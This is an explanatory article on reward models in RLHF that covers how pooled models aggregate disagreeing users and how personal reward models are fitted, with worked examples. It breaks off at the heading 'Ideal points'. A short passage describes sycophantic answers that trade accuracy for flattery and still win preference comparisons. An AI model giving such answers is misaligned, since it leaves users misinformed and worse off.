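# Can individual preference models correct pooled reward models that misrepresent particular users?

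## What is a reward model, and how can it misrepresent a user?

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's answer to predict how much people will prefer it. Developers of chat assistants use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they like better. In the procedure described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human judgements and train a reward model on them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is now one of several stages in training an assistant, and it mostly shapes style and other preferences that are hard to put into rules.

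People differ in which answers they prefer. A pooled reward model is trained on everybody's judgements without regard to who gave them, so users whose tastes differ from the pool's may receive answers that suit somebody else. As a remedy, researchers have proposed personal reward models, whose scores depend on which user the system is serving. Whether personal reward models can correct the pooled one is disputed, and the answer depends in part on why the pooled model failed the user.

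### From judgements to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a human rater preferred. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One answer tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other first acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run and a rest.

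The rater is usually a paid worker, not the person who wrote the prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. They ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, giving 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine.

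To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers one answer:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training works in the other direction, from recorded preferences to rewards. For each pair, the developer computes the loss −ln sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which is small when the model scores the preferred answer well above the rejected one. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs.

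The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that one should not read a raw score as an absolute measure of quality. A standard check is held-out accuracy, the share of preference pairs not used in fitting for which the model scores the preferred answer higher.

One way developers use the finished reward model is to tune the policy, the language model that writes the answers. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring answers. Developers normally subtract from the score a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the policy's starting behaviour, because a policy trained too strongly to maximise the score can produce answers that score well without being good.

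The other use is best-of-several selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The system samples several answers and shows the user the one the reward model scores highest. *WebGPT* (2021), which tested OpenAI's web-browsing question-answerer, reports that people preferred the highest-scoring of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time.

### A worked example

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, imagines a population in which 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. Suppose that each person always chooses their own favourite, and call the reward gap between the blunt and the cautious answer d. The average loss is

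L(d) = −0.6 ln sigmoid(d) − 0.4 ln sigmoid(−d)

Its slope is sigmoid(d) − 0.6, which is zero when sigmoid(d) = 0.6, or d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. At this value of d, the model correctly predicts that 60% of the population will choose the blunt answer.

The problem arises when a developer optimises a policy to maximise this reward. The policy then gives the blunt answer every time, because that answer scores 0.41 higher. The size of the majority makes no difference. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* with a split of 51 to 49, where the gap is only 0.04.

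The penalty for drift reduces this by an amount that depends on β. If the starting policy gives each answer half of the time, the odds that the tuned policy gives the blunt answer are 1.5^(1/β). It is blunt 60% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.1. Best-of-several selection has a similar effect. With four samples from the same starting policy, the user sees a cautious answer only if all four are cautious, which happens one time in 16.

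No cleverer pooled model would escape the problem. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, treat the choice as a game in which a player must pick an answer before learning who the user is. If a share p of users prefers one answer, the best the player can do is max(p, 1 − p), here 60%. So no model blind to identity can predict more than 60% of these choices. Giving the two answers in proportion to their popularity is worse, because it matches the user's taste only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A player who learns the user's identity first can reach 100%. (A user who writes "be blunt" in the prompt has removed the blindness without any personal model.)

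That gain of 40 points depends on people being consistent. If each person instead picked the blunt answer six times out of ten, the pooled data and the gap of 0.41 would be the same, but a personal reward model would gain nothing. Distinguishing the two cases requires several judgements from each person, with a record of who gave them.

### Four reasons for a poor fit

Having a minority taste, as in the 60/40 example, is one way a user can lose out. Such disagreement is common in practice. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind two datasets of human judgements and found that raters preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. In samples of these disagreements, the length of the answer played a part in about four cases in ten, and an ambiguous prompt in about one in five. When the prompt is ambiguous,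 a clarifying question might help more than a model of the user.

Raters who disagree about one pair may not split the same way on the next, so a user is in a lasting minority only if they repeatedly disagree with the majority. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each user's choice matched the majority's. Among the five busiest human raters of a collection of Reddit summaries, the rate ranged from 81% to 87%, which leaves a personal model little to correct. In a dataset of simulated users, where eight existing reward models supplied the preferences instead of people, it ranged from 33% to 93%. Personal reward models are designed for lasting minority tastes and could correct that kind of misrepresentation most directly, but how often such tastes occur among real users is much less certain than the simulated data suggest.

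A reward model may also serve a user badly because people like them were not among the raters. The InstructGPT contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven openly available reward models to score answer options from American opinion surveys, then compared the resulting distributions with those of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched the public overall, but the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Adding a prompt that described the target group did not remove the differences. Survey options are very different from chat answers, and the comparison does not trace the bias to the choice of raters, so this is evidence of uneven representation more than of its cause.

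A personal reward model can repair part of this, since the user's own judgements supply what the pool lacked. But most personal models rely heavily on patterns learned from other people's data, and a taste that no rater had may be hard to express in terms of those patterns. Consistent with this, Barreto and colleagues derive a theoretical upper limit on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. However many judgements each rater gives, that limit falls to zero only as the developer adds raters.

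Noisy labels are a separate problem, which arises because people misread answers, hurry, or have no firm view. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to judge the same pairs of answers to their own queries, and they chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. These rates come from a small sample. If a person picks their real favourite with probability q, independently each time, two sessions agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 68% agreement implies q = 80%. On that assumption, even a perfect model of the person would predict only about 80% of their choices.

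With that level of noise in the 60/40 example, the best pooled model predicts 56% of choices and the best personal model predicts 80%, so the possible gain shrinks from 40 percentage points to 24. Dong and colleagues state the general rule that personalisation can raise accuracy above the pooled model's, but only up to the user's own consistency. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement among raters, likewise separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it cannot. A personal reward model does not remove noise. The errors average out over many judgements from one user, but with few judgements the model may treat a random error as a preference, and pooling is then safer.

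Finally, the policy may never offer an answer that the user would like. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who writes that they are struggling with a loss and would welcome comfort that draws on their faith. If the policy produces only secular condolences, raters never compare them with religious ones, so no reward model can learn the difference from their ratings.

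To see how common this is, the researchers asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers written to express different values, then classified 21 language models' own answers to the same prompts. In English, the models' answers clustered at the secular and individualist end and matched only 41% of the participants' preference scores. A set of four answers sampled from one model included a traditional one 15% of the time on average. When the researchers asked the model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, the share rose to 60%.

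A personal reward model cannot help on its own here, because selection cannot pick an answer that is not among the candidates, and tuning cannot reinforce one that the policy never produces. The developer first has to get the policy to produce a wider range of answers.

### Taste, fact and harm

A preference pair records which answer a person chose, but not why. Suppose two answers give different doses for a medicine, and the user prefers the one with the wrong dose because it sounds more certain. The loss function treats that choice like a choice between a short and a long answer, so a personal reward model fitted to it would score the wrong dose higher. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Such cases also appear among the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues sorted for *Diverging Preferences*, where errors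 in an answer contributed to 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other.

Gârbacea argues in favour of personal models, but only for some aspects of a response. She would let tone, length, layout and technical level follow the individual's preferences, since the effects fall mainly on the person who chose them. She would keep standards for factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms third parties the same for everyone. On politically or emotionally charged subjects, she would allow adaptation only with safeguards and user control. These categories are not always easy to separate, since a preference for fewer caveats is a matter of style unless a caveat contains important information. The distinction still affects what counts as misrepresentation, because a pooled model that gives a false answer a low score has not misrepresented a user who wanted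 to hear that answer.

### What would count as a correction

A personal reward model could correct a pooled one in three senses. It might predict the user's choices better, which researchers test by measuring accuracy on choices held out from training. The user might prefer the answers that a system produces with the personal model's help. Or those answers might serve the user better, by being accurate and useful for what the user was trying to do.

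Better prediction does not always lead to better answers. In the 60/40 example, a model that perfectly predicts a cautious user's choices makes no difference if all the candidate answers are blunt. Knowing more about a user does not guarantee an answer they prefer, either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared answers written with and without access to the user's personal memories, though it did not tune answers with personal reward models. Under ordinary instructions, users preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. When the instructions pushed the assistant to use the memories wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

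Users sometimes prefer answers that don't serve them. A sycophantic answer, which sacrifices accuracy or the user's interests to please the user through agreement or flattery, can win a comparison and still leave the user worse off. Held-out accuracy cannot detect this because it measures only how well the model predicts the user's choices, including choices swayed by flattery. Testing whether answers serve the user therefore requires evidence besides the choice, such as whether the answer was true or the task succeeded.

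## What does a pooled reward model learn when users disagree?

A pooled reward model gives the higher score to the answer most people prefer when there are only two, but with three or more, it can give the top score to one answer even though most people prefer another answer to it. This happens because a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's preference pairs ranks answers by Borda count, which measures how often, on average, people prefer each answer to the others.

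### The Borda theorem

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this for any data with "hidden context", which is anything that influences a choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, mood and interpretation of the instructions.

Let p(a, b) be the share of comparisons in which people choose answer a over answer b. The Borda count of a is the average of p(a, b) over all answers b, with a's comparison against itself counting as one half. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Under these conditions, a receives a higher reward than b exactly when a has the higher Borda count.

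The proof rests on what happens at the minimum of the training loss, where the slope with respect to each answer's reward is zero. For answer a, that condition is

Σ sigmoid(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c), with both sums running over every other answer c

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number a actually had. Training therefore matches each answer's total wins, but not necessarily its wins against any particular answer. Adding one half to both sides, for a's comparison with itself, makes the left side the same increasing function of the reward for every answer, so an answer with more wins has a higher reward. The usual penalty on large rewards does not change this order.

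Real training never meets these conditions exactly, so Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran a simulation. The options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number, and an option of 0.8 or above was worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability. The average worth therefore rose across the whole range, while the Borda count dropped from 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8. The learned reward closely followed the Borda count.

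Developers do not usually choose this rule on purpose. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) review machine-learning systems that combine many people's preferences. They observe that the rule comes with the training objective even when designers intend to take no position on how to combine preferences.

### Five people and three colours

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate the consequence with five people's favourite colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Each colour scores a point whenever a person ranks it above another colour:

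- Red: 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7
- Blue: 2 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 6
- Green: 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives red the highest reward, although blue is the first choice of three people out of five. The rewards are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. They imply that 58% of people would choose red over blue, when in fact 40% do. The model makes this error because it gives each colour a single reward, and those rewards also have to fit the votes against green, which red won every time and blue won only three times in five.

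If the three pairs count equally, the fitted model picks the preferred colour in 67% of comparisons. A single ranking of blue, red, green would do so in 73%, and a personal reward model in 100%. So about a fifth of the personal model's advantage over the fitted model in this example comes from poor pooling, which a better pooled model could fix.

The result also depends on which options the developer includes. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. Adding green makes red the winner, even though green is nobody's first choice and nobody's opinion of red and blue has changed. The three blue supporters could make blue win again by falsely ranking green above red, which would give blue 6 points, green 5 and red 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who want to influence a model have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

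Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard red as the wrong answer because a majority wants blue. That is not obvious, because red may have the higher average utility (how much an option is worth to a person). If everyone's first, second and third choices have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, red averages 1.4 and blue 1.2. With the same rankings, blue has the higher average if its three supporters care a great deal about getting it and hardly distinguish the other two colours.

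Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general. Suppose half of users gain 3 from getting one answer instead of another, and the other half lose 1, for an average gain of 1. In a second population, half gain 1 and half lose 3, for an average loss of 1. Both populations split 50–50 between the two answers, so no algorithm given only the pooled choices can distinguish them.

The Borda count does rank answers by average utility if people's departures from that average are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer. The ranking can go wrong when a few answers matter enormously to some people. One example is a college-admissions assistant whose customers are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The pooled reward model then scores answers higher if they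 leave the grant out, which spares most customers a small annoyance but deprives poorer students of information they badly need.

### How much average utility can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put a limit on the damage. They assign every user a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and define

distortion = best achievable average utility ÷ average utility of the policy obtained

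A method's overall distortion is the largest value this ratio can take over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the policy that is best on average, and a distortion of 4 means it might achieve only a quarter of what was possible.

Users in this framework choose with some randomness, preferring x to y with probability sigmoid(k(u(x) − u(y))), where k measures how decisive people are. (Gölz and colleagues write β for k, but β is the drift penalty here.) With k = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99% of the time. Some randomness is useful because how often people choose an answer then reflects how strongly they prefer it. If everybody always chose their favourite, the distortion of the Borda count would have no upper limit.

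The main bounds depend on the quantity

D = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)), which is close to k/2 when k is large

When there are many answers and each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D. Standard RLHF without a drift penalty can have a distortion of about k when k is large, but its distortion never exceeds D². With k = 5, D is 2.5 and D² is 6.4, so the best possible method guarantees about 39% of the achievable average utility, and RLHF guarantees at least 16%.

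RLHF's worst-case distortion is higher when the policy has to stay close to its starting behaviour, and it then grows exponentially with k. Gölz and colleagues construct an example with a popular answer, c, that appears in nearly all the comparisons but that the policy can hardly ever produce. The rewards of the other two answers, a and b, then depend almost entirely on how each fares against c. A tiny minority that loves b can push its reward above that of a, even though a is far better on average, and the tuned policy will produce b. If the developer's draws of the two answers in a pair are also correlated, the distortion can be unbounded even at a fixed k.

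These worst-case results do not measure how much users of existing assistants lose. The exponential result requires a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match.

### Why more users may not help

The lower bound D holds for any number of users. To see why, suppose that k = 5 and that just under 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining users value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. When the special answer is in a pair, the minority chooses it 99% of the time and the majority 38% of the time, for an overall average of 50%. Every other pair also splits 50-50, because each user values the ordinary answers equally.

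The special answer has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others. But the data are indistinguishable from coin tosses whichever answer is special, so a developer can only guess which one it is. With another million users, the developer could measure the 50% rate more precisely but would still have to guess.

Asking every user to judge the same pair twice would reveal that the special answer is divisive, because the two judgements agree 62% of the time when the pair includes it and 50% of the time otherwise. This wouldn't show whether the answer is better or worse than the others on average. The agreement rate would also be 62% in a mirror-image population, where a minority strongly dislikes the answer and the majority slightly favours it. A third judgement distinguishes the two populations. In the original population, the special answer wins all three comparisons for 24%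 of users and loses all three for 19%, and in the mirror image these figures are reversed.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out in general how many repetitions a developer needs to rank AI models by average utility. Each sampled user compares one pair of models on one task d times. The required d depends on Δ, the smallest gap in average utility between any two models.

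A natural approach is to estimate each user's utility difference from their choices, restrict the estimate to the possible range of −1 to 1, and average over users. This requires at least on the order of 1/Δ² repetitions. For a user whose true difference is 1, the estimate can be too low but never too high, which creates a bias of order 1/√d that averaging over more users doesn't remove.

Aiyer and Shao correct the bias by changing the estimate. If a model wins w of the d comparisons and loses l, one of their methods uses

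(H(w) − H(l))/k, where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H(0) = 0

The bias of this estimate shrinks exponentially as d grows, so the number of repetitions needed is of order log(1/Δ). They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this logarithmic growth. If the gap Δ is ten times smaller, the first method needs about 100 times as many repetitions, while the second needs only a fixed number more. Another of their algorithms randomises the number of comparisons per user and needs only a constant number on average.

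The proofs assume that a user's repeated choices are independent once the user, task and pair are fixed. People may remember what they chose a minute ago, which would make their repeated choices less informative than they are in the theory. Repeated choices are also scarce. Aiyer and Shao note that a January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average.

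### How far people disagree, and how alike the answers are

The theory doesn't establish how much real users differ. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which describes a survey of 15,000 people in five countries. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with a wedding toast, and picked one of four answers to each. Two answers expressed opposite values, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer of Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B model. Preferences varied widely within each country but were distributed similarly across countries, so a separate model for each country would have missed most of the variation.

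Participants also often chose the default answer, picking it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The finding that models' answers matched only 41% of preference scores comes from the main analysis, which excludes those choices. Excluding them isolates people's values but overstates how badly the default served participants.

The spread of scores is also weaker evidence of lasting tastes than it looks. Once default choices are removed, an average participant's score on each scale is based on roughly three to five answers. Someone choosing at random among the three non-default options would often score far from the middle, so some of the spread must be noise. Participants also judged prompts they had not written.

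Zhang and colleagues then collected the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons over 26 conversations, compared with 19 over 6 in PRISM, an earlier public dataset that also records who made each choice. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can separate disagreement about an answer from differences in what people ask. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. Researchers have since used the dataset to test personal reward models.

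The most unusual part of the design is how it chooses candidate answers. For the first turn of each conversation, the researchers had a model write three contrasting answers together and added a default answer as the fourth. Earlier datasets usually sampled each answer independently, which tends to produce four very similar answers.

As in the earlier example of the secular condolences, a user's choices between near-identical answers reveal little about their tastes, even if we fit a separate reward to each user. Suppose a user's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, one of which is religious content. If neither answer has any, that feature's weight drops out of the loss. Any weight then fits the data equally well, whether the user is devout or an atheist, and more comparisons of this kind can't determine it.

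Zhang and colleagues tested the effect with simulated preferences. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the answers to about 5,500 PRISM prompts according to one value at a time, for example by picking the most traditional of four answers. Each set of labels came from one judge applying one value, so it contained no disagreement to average away. The experiment therefore resembles fitting a personal model to one user who labels far more prompts than any real user would.

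The researchers tuned two Llama models on these labels and had the same judge compare the tuned models with the untuned ones, so a win rate of 50% means no change. The figures below are for the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model after direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

| Target value | Answers sampled independently from one model | Answers from 21 models | Contrasting answers written together by one model |
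|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival (economic and physical security) | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Using 21 different models helped much less than asking one model for contrasting answers. The judge agreed with hand labels 86% of the time on the traditional–secular scale and 78% on the other, but the same judge labelled all the datasets, so the large differences between columns come mainly from the candidate answers. A developer who fits personal rewards to near-identical answers could easily conclude that users have no distinct tastes, even though the users had no chance to express any.

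### Repairs that keep one model for everybody

Some of these problems have remedies that do not require a model of each user. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, replaces the single reward for an answer with a range of possible rewards. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and the probability that people prefer a to b becomes

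P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b))/√(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution

With this extra freedom, the model can now match all three vote shares in the colour example almost exactly, by giving blue a very large standard deviation and a slightly higher mean than red. A developer who ranks by the mean then ranks blue first, while one who ranks by the bottom of each range ranks red first, which no user ranks last.

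Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the human-labelled data under the opposite objective, so that the prompt would not reveal which objective applied. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, the ordinary pooled model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25% of cases. A distributional model that ranked answers by the lowest 1% of their score range did so in 13% of cases. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

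This helps identify answers that divide people. But the hidden context in the experiment was the labelling objective, not the user's identity, and a wide range does not show which users like the answer. When the developer ranks cautiously, users who would have welcomed a divisive answer do not get it.

Maximal lotteries, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues favour, change the voting rule instead. The rule assigns a probability to each answer so that no other assignment would beat it on average in head-to-head votes, counting the size of each majority. If one answer beats all the others, it gets a probability of 100%. If red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, all by the same margin, each colour gets a third. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method in which the policy competes against alternative policies, approximates this rule. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's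 distortion never exceeds D, even with a limit on drift, so no method does better in the worst case from one comparison per user.

However, a maximal lottery can be worse than the Borda count for a person in the minority. In the colour example, it always returns blue, which two of the five people rank last. In the earlier case where 60% of users want blunt answers and 40% want cautious ones, it always returns the blunt answer.

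A developer could instead choose the policy that makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for first, second and third choices, this policy shows red two-thirds of the time and blue one-third. Both groups then average 1.33, so the overall average is also 1.33, slightly below the 1.4 from always showing red.

| Method | Colour shown | Two people who rank red, green, blue | Three people who rank blue, red, green |
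|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Red | First choice | Second choice |
| Distributional learning, ranked cautiously | Red | First choice | Second choice |
| Maximal lottery | Blue | Last choice | First choice |
| Worst-off group | Red 2/3, blue 1/3 | First choice 2/3 of the time, otherwise last | Second choice 2/3 of the time, otherwise first |
| Personal reward | Red or blue, depending on the user | First choice | First choice |

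To protect the worst-off group, a developer must know which groups exist and be able to compare utilities between them, and pooled preference pairs don't provide the information for either. This approach also uses group averages, so it doesn't help a person whose tastes differ from their group's. In the blunt-or-cautious case, with a utility of 1 for the preferred style and 0 for the other, it would show each style half the time. Cautious users would do better than under majority rule, but every user would still get the wrong style in half of their conversations.

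## How is a reward model fitted to one person?

A developer could train a separate reward model on each user's own choices, but this typically takes thousands of preference pairs per person (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, 2025). Personal reward models therefore learn mostly from many people's choices and only a little from the individual's. Some methods fit a few numbers to each user's answers. Others give a shared model the user's history, or a summary of it, as an extra input, without fitting anything to the user.

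### A shared basis with personal weights

The methods that fit a few numbers rely on a shared basis, a small set of reward functions φ₁, φ₂ and so on that is the same for every user. Each function scores an answer y to a prompt x, and a user's personal reward is a weighted sum of the scores:

rᵤ(x, y) = Σₖ wᵤₖ φₖ(x, y), where k runs from 1 to K, the number of functions

If φ₁ measures brevity, for example, wᵤ₁ is large for a user who likes short answers. The Bradley–Terry model applies to personal rewards just as it does to pooled ones.

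The idea comes from recommender systems, which predict how much someone will like a film from their opinions of a few other films. A recommender can keep a list of scores for each film, but a chat assistant's answers are new each time, so the basis functions have to compute their scores from the text. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest way to build such functions. The developer replaces the single-output final layer of an existing reward model with a layer that has K outputs.

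This adds very few parameters for each user. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, used a reward model that represents each answer by 4,096 numbers, and they tuned their method with K = 8. The new layer then has 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 parameters, which all users share, and each user adds eight more. A separate final layer would add 4,096 parameters for each user.

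To train the model, the developer needs preference pairs with a record of who made each choice, though a code number will do in place of a name. With the personal reward, the usual loss for one pair becomes

−ln sigmoid(Σₖ wᵤₖ (φₖ(preferred) − φₖ(rejected)))

The developer adjusts the basis and every user's weights together to lower the average loss. For a user who was absent from training, the developer freezes the basis and fits only that person's K weights to a few of their answers.

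Fitting the weights alone is a logistic regression, which has no false minima where the algorithm can get stuck. Fitting the basis and the weights together is harder because the loss depends on their product. Doubling a basis function and halving everyone's weight on it leaves the rewards unchanged, as does replacing brevity and caution with their sum and difference and adjusting the weights to match. A learned basis function therefore need not correspond to any quality that people have a name for. When Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label the main directions in their basis, they did find recognisable themes, such as informal against formal and concise against elaborate, but they had trained the basis on simulated users whose tastes they had defined in those terms.

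The record of who made each choice matters during training as well as when the model is later fitted to a new user. Barreto and colleagues simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of an answer, such as its length or the number of adverbs. When they trained an ordinary pooled model and then refitted its final layer to each new user, the result predicted choices no better than the pooled model. Their explanation is that training without identities doesn't produce features that capture the differences between users. For instance, if half of the raters like caveats and half dislike them, a feature that detects caveats doesn't help to predict the pooled choices. Another possible reason is that they used only ten answers per user, far too few to determine all the weights in an ordinary final layer.

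### Two features and three answers

Suppose that the basis has two functions, brevity and caution, and that each scores an answer as 0 or 1. The weights that suit the population are 0.5 for both. A new user then makes three choices:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Brevity gap | Caution gap | Reward gap at the start | Probability the model gave to the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
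| 1 | Long, cautious | Short, blunt | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Long, blunt | Short, blunt | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.62 |
| 3 | Short, cautious | Long, blunt | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.27 |

One step of gradient descent changes each weight by the gap in that feature times the probability in the last column, summed over the three choices and multiplied by a step size. Choices that the model already predicted well therefore have little effect. With a step size of 1, the new weights are

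- Brevity: 0.5 − 0.50 − 0.62 + 0.27 = −0.35
- Caution: 0.5 + 0.50 + 0 + 0.27 = 1.27

The model now ranks all three pairs correctly. For two equally cautious answers, the predicted probability that this user prefers the shorter one has dropped from 62% to 41%.

A single mistake could have reversed the model's prediction about the user's taste in length. If the user had misread the second pair and picked the short answer, the brevity weight would have ended at 0.65 instead of −0.35.

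Repeating the step doesn't help, because some weights fit all three choices perfectly and making them larger always lowers the loss. The weights would grow forever, and the model would become certain about the user from only three choices. Developers prevent this with shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards the population average. One way is to add a penalty to the loss of λ/2 times the squared distance between the user's weights and the population's. With λ = 1, the best weights are 0.00 for brevity and 1.03 for caution, so the model treats the user as indifferent to length. With λ = 0.1, they are −0.93 and 2.51, so the model predicts that the user strongly dislikes short answers. Three choices are too few to show which is right, so developers normally pick the λ whose fitted weights best predict choices left out of the fitting.

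The same calculation can suggest what to ask next. Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, keeps track of how uncertain each combination of weights is by means of the matrix

H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) Δ Δᵀ

In the formula, I is the identity matrix, Δ is the column of feature gaps for an answered comparison, and p is the predicted probability of the user's choice. PReF shrinks weights towards zero rather than the population average, but this doesn't change the formula. For the fit with λ = 1, the diagonal entries of H are 1.64 for brevity and 1.39 for caution, and the other two entries are zero. A smaller diagonal entry means less information about that feature's weight, so the next question should be about caution. The method would have the language model write two answers that match in length but differ in how many caveats they contain.

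In tests on simulated users, PReF needed fewer questions with this rule than with questions chosen at random. But H only measures uncertainty about the weights, so it can't reveal that a user cares about something no basis function detects, no matter how many questions the user answers.

### Opposite tastes and negative weights

Methods differ in which weights they allow, and this affects which users they can represent. LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, requires each user's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. Each basis function then works like a typical taste, and each user is a blend of these tastes.

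The drawback of non-negative weights is that they can't represent a user who dislikes what a basis function rewards. Suppose that two answers differ only in brevity. The reward of the short answer minus that of the long one equals the user's weight on brevity, so a user who prefers the long answer needs a negative weight. In the example, LoRe's best fit for the new user would have a weight of 0 on brevity and 1 on caution. It would fit the first and third choices but predict the second no better than chance.

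Adding a second basis function that rewards length fixes this, because a user who prefers long answers can put their weight on it. Every preference that can go in either direction then needs two functions. With only one basis function, every user's weight must equal 1 because each user's weights sum to 1, so LoRe becomes a pooled reward model.

Eldagla and colleagues tested the limitation on 60 simulated users, each of whom liked some qualities and disliked others. For 37% of the distinct pairs of answers, users disagreed about which was better. With a single basis function, LoRe predicted 51% of held-out choices, about chance, while their own method, which allows negative weights, predicted 89%. With two functions, LoRe also reached 89%. The constraint therefore seriously reduces accuracy only when the basis is too small to include each function's opposite.

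Their method, reward basis decomposition, splits each user's weights into two parts:

wᵤ = w̄ + δᵤ

The population term w̄ is the same for everyone, and the personal deviation δᵤ can be positive or negative. In the example, the population's weight on brevity is 0.5, and a deviation of −0.85 brings the user's weight to −0.35. Another user with a deviation of +0.3 would have a weight of 0.8. A single basis function can therefore represent users with opposite tastes.

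The training loss penalizes the size of the population's reward and the size of the personal deviations separately, so the developer can control how far individuals depart from the average without weakening the average. For an unseen user, the developer freezes the basis and w̄ and fits only δᵤ. Setting δᵤ to zero gives a pooled model with the same basis, so comparing the two models shows what the personal part contributes. On two datasets of real people's choices, Eldagla and colleagues found no measurable contribution, although the method did recover artificial preferences that they had planted.

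The two methods also weight users differently. LoRe averages the loss within each user before summing across users, so everyone has equal influence on the basis. Reward basis decomposition averages over all pairs, so a rater with 600 choices has ten times the influence of one with 60. Its population term therefore gives more weight to the preferences of people who answered most, and shrinkage pulls every new user's estimate towards that term.

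### Ideal points

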